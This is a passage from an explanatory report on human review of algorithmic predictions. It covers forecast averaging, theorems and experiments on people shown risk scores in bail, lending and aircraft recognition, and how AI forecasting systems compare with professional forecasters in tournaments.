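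The right criterion also depends on the algorithm's output. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best reviewer uses two criteria, requiring less evidence of danger when the system has raised an alert and more when it has not. Overall accuracy does not reveal which criteria a reviewer uses, because two reviewers can reach the same accuracy with different ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) therefore recommends examining the criteria that a system encourages as well as performance.

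### Averaging two forecasts

When the forecasts are probabilities, a court can average them instead of choosing between them. Suppose the algorithm's errors and the judge's errors each average out to zero, and have standard deviations (roughly, typical sizes) of s₁ and s₂. Their correlation, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average's error is then

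(s₁² + s₂² + 2·r·s₁·s₂) / 4.

Suppose the algorithm is typically off by 10 points and the judge by 12, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The formula gives (100 + 144 + 48) / 4 = 73, a typical error of 8.5 points, so the average beats the algorithm. If the judge is instead off by 18 points and the correlation is 0.5, the formula gives (100 + 324 + 180) / 4 = 151, a typical error of 12.3 points, and the court would do better to use the algorithm alone. When the errors are uncorrelated, the weaker forecaster's typical error can be up to about 1.7 times the stronger one's before a plain average becomes less accurate than the stronger forecaster alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 1.3 times.

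A weighted average can do better, but someone has to know the weights. In the second example, the judge's forecast should get a weight of only 4%.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) shows that a weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one's forecasts. The study used 4,974 questions about events whose outcomes were known. Each question had an existing forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. Four open-weight language models forecast the same events in retrospect, without seeing the existing forecasts. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts after recalibration. Yet combining the language models' forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned from earlier questions, improved on the recalibrated forecasts by 3.35%. The machine was usually the weaker forecaster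 in this study, but the same algebra applies when a human reviewer is weaker than the machine.

The potential improvement in Brier score from combining the language model's forecast with the existing one fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072 when the model saw the existing forecast first, presumably because this made their errors more similar. If the same holds for judges, a court that wants to average a judge's estimate with the score should record the estimate before showing the judge the score.

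People can also improve the judgments of a more accurate machine. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked 171 neuroscientists which of two versions of a study's abstract gave the real results. Three Llama 2 language models did slightly better than the experts, but adding one expert's answer, weighted by the expert's stated confidence, still improved every combination of the models. The experts and models found different cases hard, and both tended to be right more often when they were more confident. However, Llama 2 is now an old model, and even in 2024 Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest systems because people might have little to add to a vastly superior one.

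*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) formalizes this worry. Complementarity is possible only if an AI system, as it improves, becomes good enough to help people before it becomes good enough to replace them. The range between those two points narrows as the human's information overlaps more with the system's. In pretrial release, a better algorithm therefore shrinks the judge's contribution unless the judge knows things that are not in the file.

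### No free lunch

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that, for yes-or-no predictions, there is essentially no rule for combining a judge's forecast with an algorithm's that never does harm. The result applies to calibrated forecasters and to any fixed rule that turns their forecasts into a yes or a no. If, in every population, such a rule is at least as accurate as the *worst* forecaster, then it must in effect always follow the same forecaster.

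An example with 24 defendants shows how averaging can fail:

| Defendants | Judge's forecast of a missed hearing | Algorithm's forecast | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 45% | Miss court |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | 45% | Miss court |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 30% | Appear |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | 30% | Appear |
| 7 | 0% | 30% | 15% | Appear |
| 7 | 30% | 0% | 15% | Appear |

Both forecasters are calibrated. The judge, for instance, gives five people a 60% chance of missing court, and three of them do. If a forecast above 50% counts as predicting that the person will miss court, the judge and the algorithm are each right about 19 people. The average never reaches 50%, so it predicts that everyone will appear and is right about only 18. Following whichever forecast is further from 50% gives the same 18.

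The proof generalises this. If a rule does not always follow the judge and does not always follow the algorithm, it must contradict each of them for at least one pair of forecasts. Peng and colleagues construct one population in which contradicting the judge is a mistake and another in which contradicting the algorithm is a mistake, then combine the two.

The theorem covers only the worst case, so it does not show that combining forecasts usually fails, and it applies only to yes-or-no accuracy. In the example, averaging improves the Brier score from 0.138 for either forecaster to 0.104, and under squared error a plain average can never do worse than the weaker forecaster. A county that reports probabilities can therefore average more safely than one that reports only "high risk" or "low risk".

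There are two broad ways around the result. First, if forecasters make unrelated errors, a majority vote among them can be more accurate than any one of them. Second, a reviewer can use a record of past combinations of forecasts and the outcomes that followed. Anyone who had kept such a record for these defendants would know that a 60% forecast paired with a 30% forecast always meant a missed hearing, and could classify all 24 correctly. Calibration alone does not reveal this pattern, and courts that keep only the final decision cannot learn it.

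Under the theorem, a court can also safely let a judge override the algorithm when the judge is certain that it is wrong, provided that the judge is always right when certain. Being 95% sure is not enough, because a judge who is right 95% of the time overall may be right much less often when disagreeing with the algorithm. In Meehl's classic example of a justified exception, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg, and few facts about a defendant are as conclusive as that.

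### Testing for private information

Since so much depends on private information, it would help to know whether a particular group of experts has any. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this that works even when the experts are less accurate than the algorithm. Comparing accuracy is not enough, because noise in the experts' judgments can hide real knowledge.

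The test pairs cases with identical or nearly identical recorded facts, then swaps the experts' decisions within each pair or leaves them in place, at random. If the experts' decisions depend only on the recorded facts and noise, swapping should not systematically change their accuracy. The actual decisions should be more accurate than the swapped ones if the experts also used unrecorded information that helps predict the outcome. Repeating the random swaps many times shows how often chance alone would produce accuracy as high as the experts'.

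Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a points table like the PSA, uses nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse, to estimate a patient's risk. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% of all patients turned out to need it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1, in line with existing guidelines, would have been right 60% of the time. It would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, while the doctors caught 99%.

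Those figures alone don't justify letting the score decide, because the doctors evidently knew something that was not in it. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. Chance would produce such a result less than once in a thousand tries. The doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

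The result is a reason to keep doctors involved, or to add their information to the formula, but it doesn't show that doctors should make the final decision. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs provided any evidence, since in the rest the swap would have changed nothing. The test also needs many closely matched cases, so it works poorly when an algorithm uses hundreds of facts. And it assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, so it can't be applied directly to bail, where jail prevents a missed hearing. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose actions are meant to change students' outcomes. It tests whether those actions predict later outcomes in ways that administrative data cannot explain.

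### Comparing designs

Usually, the reviewer sees the algorithm's output and then makes the final decision. This relies entirely on the reviewer's ability to tell good advice from bad. Seeing the advice can also make the reviewer's errors more like the algorithm's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that the reviewer's average accuracy may not reveal this, because the reviewer can improve where the algorithm is right and get worse where it is wrong. Averaging the two forecasts preserves independence if the reviewer commits to a forecast before seeing the algorithm's, but the average may be a number that neither proposed, and it is not obvious who should answer for it.

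Deferral sends only selected cases to a person. Suppose an algorithm is 90% accurate on 1,000 cases and refers the 100 it is least sure about, where it would have got only 60 right. A reviewer who gets 75 of them right raises overall accuracy to 91.5%, even if that person would do much worse than the algorithm on the full caseload. If the 100 cases were chosen at random, the algorithm would be expected to get 90 right, and a reviewer who still got 75 right would lower overall accuracy to 88.5%. Deferral therefore improves accuracy only when the referred cases that only the reviewer gets right outnumber those that only the algorithm gets right. The same condition applies to overrides, but with deferral, meeting it depends more on how the cases are selected, and the EDPS has warned that many systems select them badly.

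The hybrid confirmation tree instead uses a second person as a tie-breaker. The first person and the algorithm decide independently, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, the second person's independent decision breaks the tie. The algorithm's answer therefore stands unless both people separately contradict it.

This makes the tree easy to compare with other kinds of override. Suppose two people must both disagree with the algorithm to reverse it, each is right 80% of the time, and everyone's errors are independent. They will reverse 64% of the algorithm's errors (0.8²) and 4% of its correct answers (0.2²). A 90% accurate algorithm then becomes 92.8% accurate, and the second person is needed only in the 26% of cases where the first disagrees with the algorithm. With a 98% accurate algorithm, however, accuracy drops to 95.4%, because the mistaken reversals outnumber the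 corrected errors.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, simulated the method on six datasets by combining judgements that people and algorithms had already made separately. Compared with a majority vote of three people, the tree was more accurate by 2.3 percentage points for predicting criminal rearrest, 7.9 for spotting deepfake videos, and 8.5 and 10.4 for two sets of skin cancer images. For world events, the gain was 4.5 points on questions from ForecastBench, which compares human and AI forecasters, and 10.4 on data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than the three-person vote, with the largest saving in the rearrest data, and it was more accurate than majority votes of 15 people.

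In all six datasets, though, the algorithm by itself was more accurate than the tree, so if only accuracy mattered, the decisions should have been left to the algorithm. The independence in the worked example is hard to find in practice. In five of the six datasets, people agreed with one another more than with the algorithm, by more than their accuracy would explain. Two people who share a mistaken belief will jointly overturn correct answers far more often than 4% of the time. The tree makes more sense where law or public trust requires human approval, because at least one person endorses every outcome.

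*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with letting a reviewer make the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, which together held more than 41,000 human decisions, with gains of 0.2 to 6.6 points. When people disagreed with correct AI advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. The tree required a second opinion in roughly a fifth to a half of cases.

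However, the tree was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who received the advice directly kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. An agency that wants human review mainly to protect against rare but serious errors might reasonably prefer to give people the advice directly, even though that design is less accurate.

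The difficulty is partly that the tree counts votes without passing on reasons. If one judge learns from a defendant that she missed her hearing because she was in hospital, and the tiebreaker sees only the file, the tiebreaker will probably side with the algorithm. The court would then lose the private information that justified having a judge. Telling the tiebreaker why the defendant missed her hearing, but not what the first judge concluded, would preserve that information and keep the tiebreaker mostly independent.

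## Laboratory experiments on people given algorithmic advice

Researchers can learn little from courtrooms about whether people can tell an algorithm's errors from its correct predictions, partly because of the selective labels problem. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by using old cases with known outcomes. Researchers usually train a model on some of the cases and write short profiles of others. Participants estimate the risk in each profile, and a randomly selected group also sees the model's score. Researchers compare the two groups' estimates to see whether the score helps people. They can also check whether participants who see the score predict better than the score alone, which is a much harder test to pass.

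### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists have found both that people shun algorithms and that they prefer them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the first tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In several of their experiments, the task was to forecast how well business students would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate they were. Others saw a person's, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it forecast more accurately than the person. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that many more people chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly.

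Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants revised their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

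Differences in experimental conditions explain much of the disagreement between Dietvorst's and Logg's results. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes and, in the original experiments, had to either use its forecasts unchanged or reject them. Logg's participants had seen no mistakes and could adjust their estimates partway toward the algorithm's advice. They were also comparing the algorithm's advice with advice from strangers, and their preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. National security professionals, who were experienced forecasters, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

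Judges reading risk scores are closer to the conditions that produce algorithm aversion, since the alternative is their own professional opinion. They also see an unrepresentative sample of the tool's mistakes. They may hear about a defendant who scored low and was arrested again, but not about one who scored high, was jailed, and would not have been arrested again if released.

### People with a risk score

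Green's critique of human oversight draws partly on experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read profiles of 25 defendants whom American courts had released before trial, and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again. The algorithmic advice was a score from a model that used five facts, including age and earlier arrests. Its AUC was 0.67, similar to that of the instruments courts use. Participants could earn up to $2 extra for accurate forecasts.

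Green and Chen ran a larger version in 2019, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In it, 1,156 people judged defendants and 732 judged whether borrowers would default on loans from Lending Club, an online lender. The table gives the results as Brier scores, so lower is better. Its last column shows the score for ignoring the profiles and answering 30% every time, calculated from the share of cases that ended badly.

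| Cases | People alone | People shown the score | Score alone | 30% every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, first experiment | 0.244 | 0.214 | 0.193 | about 0.21 |
| Defendants, second experiment | 0.250 | 0.226 | 0.197 | 0.219 |
| Loans, second experiment | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.177 | 0.194 |

The score helped people in all three comparisons, but they would have done better still by copying it. In the first experiment, 24% of the participants who saw the score did better than the score over their 25 cases, while 64% did worse.

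The last column makes the result look worse for the participants. Unaided people in the second experiment did no better with defendants than someone answering 50% every time, and even those who saw the score did slightly worse than someone answering 30%. This suggests that much of the score's benefit came from correcting people's exaggerated idea of how often defendants get into trouble. A court could do that more cheaply by telling judges the local rate. (It would not help them choose whom to detain, of course, since a constant forecast cannot rank anyone.)

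Participants were also poor judges of accuracy, including their own. In the first experiment, the more confident they were, the less accurate their forecasts tended to be, and their ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw. Nobody had told them how those cases turned out, which could partly explain the poor ratings, but some participants in the second experiment learned the outcome after every forecast and their ratings were no better.

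### Uneven responses by race

A score can also affect groups differently because of how people respond to it. Green and Chen measured its influence on the forecast for each defendant as

(t − c) / (r − c),

where c is the average forecast of people who did not see the score, t is the average of those who did, and r is the score's own forecast. If unaided people say 30%, the score says 50% and people who see it say 42%, its influence is 0.6.

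When the score was lower than people's unaided forecast, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Double counting seems to explain part of the difference. Participants raised their forecasts for defendants with long records, although the score already included those records, and Black defendants in the data had longer records on average.

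The practical difference was small. Seeing a higher score raised the average forecast by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. This gap was statistically significant when Green and Chen compared individual forecasts, but not when they compared defendants. They found the uneven influence again in their second experiment, but a later team, discussed below, did not.

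### From forecasts to decisions

Seeing a score might change both a judge's forecast and the threshold F / (F + M) described earlier, which depends on how bad the judge thinks each kind of mistake is. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment with 2,140 people to separate the two effects. Some participants decided whether to release defendants or approve government loans for home improvements. Others only forecast the risk in the same cases. Only some participants in each group saw a score. Green and Chen used the forecasters' average prediction to estimate how risky each case looked to the deciders, because asking the deciders would have drawn their attention to risk.

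In decisions about defendants, seeing the score made people more sensitive to risk. At a perceived risk of 30%, people who saw it were 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain the defendant. At 60%, they were 8.7 points more likely. Green and Chen then simulated the outcome if the score had changed only people's forecasts. The gap between Black and white detention rates would have been 5.6 points, but with the change in how people weighed risk it was 7.5. The difference is the study's headline figure, a 1.9-point increase in racial disparity. The gap widened because the change in weighing reduced detention by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 for white defendants.

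In the loan experiment, seeing the score lowered people's average forecast of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet they rejected about as many applicants with the score (23.1%) as without it (22.1%). In the simulations, the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only people's forecasts, but instead it was 23.2%. The study reports this difference of 8.3 percentage points as an 8.3% cut in government aid. Compared with having no score, the share of applicants given loans fell by only about one percentage point.

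Green and Chen conclude that the score made people more risk-averse. But the loan result could also occur if people tend to reject roughly the riskiest-looking fifth of applicants, whatever the percentages, because lowering every forecast would then leave the rejection rate unchanged. Under either explanation, an agency that introduced the score to increase lending would not achieve that goal. The pretrial result has a similar weakness because it relies on other people's forecasts. If seeing the score makes people agree more about each defendant's risk, their decisions will track the average forecast more closely, even if nobody's values have changed.

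### Ten seconds a case

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, repeated the basic experiment with different cases and examined participants' behavior more closely. Their 531 participants each judged 40 people sentenced in Pennsylvania, estimating the probability of rearrest within three years and answering yes or no to whether it would happen. When shown the model's score, participants were right about 57.5% of the time. The model was right about 66% of the time. Because 42% of the people were rearrested, answering "no" every time would have been right 58% of the time.

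Fogliato and colleagues found no evidence that the score influenced forecasts differently for Black and white defendants. Their model included race, while Green and Chen's did not, and their cases came from sentencing rather than bail, so it is hard to tell which finding is more typical. For now, the uneven response by race looks like a real risk that any county should check for, but not one that will always appear.

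The median participant took 10 seconds over a case, even though about 900 people had already failed a test of whether they were reading the profiles. Many answers were also inconsistent. When people put the chance of rearrest below 50%, they still predicted a rearrest about a quarter of the time. They may have struggled with percentages, or they may have thought it worse to miss a rearrest than to predict one wrongly. Either way, researchers cannot safely infer people's yes-or-no answers from their probabilities, although some earlier studies did so.

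Predicting rearrest also differs from sentencing. Among the Pennsylvanians convicted of drug offences, 47% of those with felonies and 45% of those with misdemeanours were arrested again, but judges had incarcerated 68% of the felony group and 21% of the misdemeanour group. The judges were punishing the more serious crime, so a better forecast of rearrest would not necessarily have changed their decisions.

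The most important limitation of all these experiments is that participants had almost no private information and, as the theory predicts, added mostly noise. We can therefore learn little from them about a judge who learns something that is not in the file. They do show that people with nothing to add rarely realise it and change the forecast anyway.

Professionals might forecast better than online workers. Portela and colleagues compared 393 online participants with a specialist group of 54 students and practitioners of data science, criminology and related fields, some of whom used the study's prison risk instrument at work. Everyone judged the same 11 cases. The specialist group's first forecasts had AUCs 0.02 to 0.09 higher than those of the online groups, and seeing the algorithm's forecast improved the accuracy of both. With so few specialists and cases, most of the differences could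 have been due to chance. Data scientists changed only 13% of their forecasts after seeing the algorithm's, while the criminology and prison specialists changed 37%, which suggests that professionals do not always resist such tools.

In group discussions afterwards, professionals who used the instrument said that they sometimes marked one item higher and another lower so that the final score matched the risk they thought appropriate. Laboratory experiments cannot capture this, because participants receive the facts already filled in. A prison's override rate could also look reassuringly low because staff who disagreed with a score had adjusted the items instead of overriding it.

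### The pooled results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks went well beyond risk forecasting. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The difference was small by conventional standards, with a Hedges' g of −0.23, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

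Results differed greatly by type of task. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when the task was to make a decision, and did significantly better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues also found gains where people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and losses where the AI was more accurate. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In one on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. People who know a task well are presumably better at noticing when the advice is wrong. Risk forecasting from a written file is a decision task in which the algorithm is usually more accurate, and both features were associated with losses.

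Combinations of people and algorithms usually did better than people alone, so a court whose judges currently decide without help could still gain from giving them a score. But an agency that already has an accurate algorithm may be considering adding a reviewer to improve it. On this evidence, the reviewer will probably make the predictions worse, unless that person has relevant information the algorithm lacks.

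The pooled experiments also predate today's language models. Stronger AI widens the gap between the system and the human reviewer, and in this data a wider gap is associated with losses. However, newer systems can also discuss a case with the reviewer instead of only providing a score.

### Friend or foe

Researchers have also tested advice in security settings, where mistakes can kill people and there is often little time to decide. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

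People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answer after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a little knowledge leading to overconfidence. The estimate for the most experienced group is based on fairly few people, because three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to 0.9. Switching is also not the same as automation bias. The recommendations were right only half the time, no better than chance on a two-way question, but participants had no way of knowing that.

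Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the aircraft's visible features against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

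Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in training. The civilians in the comparison group barely responded to the difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Giving more weight to a tested system would make sense outside the experiment, but the tested and untested advisers in this one were equally unreliable.

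Something other than the academy's training may explain the cadets' advantage. They were much better at the task itself, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and AI background. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and people who choose a military career may have examined the aircraft more carefully.

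The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% of trials for cadets and 45% for civilians. These figures deserve little weight because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to change. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them, which gives about 519 trials with advice, and the analysis includes 516.

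 The finding on wrong advice is sturdier, because switching to a wrong answer is a mistake however the trials are counted.

Oversight is also easier in aircraft recognition than in risk forecasting, because the cadets could compare the wing in the picture with the wing in the guide, while a judge has nothing to compare a 45% forecast with.

### Attempts to improve the reviewer

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the results are discouraging. In their second experiment, Green and Chen told some participants which facts had raised or lowered the score, partly to stop them counting the same facts twice. These participants' forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who saw only the score. Filling in the score's forecast as the default answer also made no significant difference. Some courts do something similar by requiring judges to justify any departure from the tool. A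 2025 review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

People use the score better when they make their own forecast before seeing it. When they were simply shown the score, it closed 46% of the performance gap between unaided people and the score for defendants, and 68% for loans. When they made their own forecast first, these figures rose to 60% and 82%. In cases where the score was higher than the human forecast, the racial difference in its influence also shrank by about four fifths. Part of the gain came from practice, because people's first forecasts improved as they saw the score on earlier cases.

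Fogliato and colleagues also asked people to make a forecast before seeing the score, and found no gain in accuracy, with 57.6% of answers right against 57.4%. Their participants had all practised on 14 cases with known outcomes, so they may have had less to learn. Surprisingly, people who made a forecast first ended up closer to the score than people who saw it immediately. Perhaps they felt less need to prove that they were thinking for themselves. Recording a first judgement takes little effort, and averaging requires it anyway, so it seems worth doing even if the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

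In Green and Chen's experiment, telling people the outcome of each case made their forecasts worse. For defendants, it removed almost all the benefit of the score. After the first outcome, the share of forecasts that matched the score dropped from 43% to an average of 26%, and people answered 0% or 100% much more often. This resembles the aversion that Dietvorst described, but Green and Chen suggest a different cause. They suggest that participants started to forecast in yes-or-no terms because the outcomes came in that form, and a 30% forecast looks wrong whichever way the case turns out.

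Feedback on many cases at once should avoid this problem, since it would show that about 30 in 100 such people get into trouble. Fogliato and colleagues came close to testing this when they explained calibration to every participant before the task and illustrated it with a chart for the tool. The participants still did worse than the score.

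## Forecasting tournaments and forecasters who use AI

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers publish questions about future events, such as whether a company will file to go public before 15 March, and each entrant gives a probability. Entrants can look up whatever they like, whereas participants in the laboratory experiments had only a short profile to read, so they had little chance of having information the algorithm lacked.

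Tournaments are a cleaner test than court records. Nearly every question gets a definite answer within months, whatever anyone predicted, so the selective labels problem doesn't arise. The same scoring rule applies to every entrant. The answers cannot be in a language model's training data, because nobody knows them when the forecasts are due.

### The human baseline

Ordinary expert intuition is a weak baseline for comparison. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, all attending advanced military education programmes. Each official judged 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts. When officials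 gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.250, and 68% of them did worse. The statements they thought more likely did tend to be true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Moving every answer closer to 50% would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

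The wording of a question also swayed them. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. An official asked whether an attack is coming will tend to overestimate the chance before looking at any evidence.

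A randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading about earlier officials' overconfidence and scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). That is a large improvement for two minutes of reading, but the group still scored worse than someone who answers 50% every time.

These were quick survey answers, and finished intelligence work may be better. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes's study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, in which the forecasts were, if anything, underconfident. Drafting and review within an agency may correct the bias or overcorrect it.

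Tournaments compare AI with much stronger forecasters. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited more than 2,000 people to forecast world events in the early 2010s, identified a small group of exceptionally accurate "superforecasters". They could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as well 300 days ahead as other participants could 60 days ahead, according to a 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has "Pros", selected for their record and for clearly explaining their reasoning. An AI system that ties with such people is probably far ahead of the average official, although nobody has given officials and AI systems the same questions.

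### Bots against professionals

Since 2024 Metaculus has run a series of forecasting tournaments, now called FutureEval, in which bots and a team of ten Pro Forecasters answer some of the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* report 173 bots and 297 scored questions for early 2026. The Pros answered a random 99 of those questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus chose a team of the ten best bots by their scores on the other 198 questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

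In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells the language model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes. The bot runs the prompt five times and combines the answers. More elaborate bots use several language models and research services.

The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened / probability the Pros gave to it).

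If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the Pros give it 75%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22. A score of zero means a tie. Unlike the Brier score, this measure has no limit on how low a single forecast can score. Bots that gave 1% to an event the Pros put at 10% would score −230 if it happened. The last column below converts each season's average back into a ratio of probabilities.

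| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Probability bots gave to actual outcomes, compared with Pros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (implied by the p-value) | 0.3% lower |

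The bots made no clear progress against the Pros for a year, then almost caught up. Part of the improvement came from newer language models, and part came from developers getting better at building bots around them. A bot with the standard prompt came second among the bots in Q2 2025, but the best bot with that prompt came 18th in spring 2026.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap between the bots and the Pros. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. The result is no evidence that the Pros are better, but it doesn't prove a tie either, since the bots could be about 6% better or worse. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its Pros by mid-2027. If anything, that date now looks late.

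The best individual forecasters kept a clearer lead over the bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. The Pro team also beat the bot team on 64% of the spring questions, and the average was close only because the bots' wins were often larger. Metaculus reports that the bots did slightly worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and better on numerical ones (+3.47), but warns against reading much into such small samples.

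Adding more bots to a team does not remove the need to choose good ones. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, in which hundreds of people and some bots compete directly. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning system alone. He said it took him under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars, the Hindustan Times reported. His system beat those of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

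The Cup is a weaker test of skill than the matches against the Pros, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters. It also rewards those who stay closest to the right answer for longest, which favours a machine that answers every question right away and keeps updating. Earlier results show how much participation matters. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots finished ahead of about 97% of 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, but only 33rd among the 54 who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. An AI winning the Cup is therefore consistent with a team of Pros still being level with the best bots.

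### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses superforecasters as its human baseline. Half its questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as share prices and conflict records. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into sub-questions, retrieves recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. On market questions it ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median forecast. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41.

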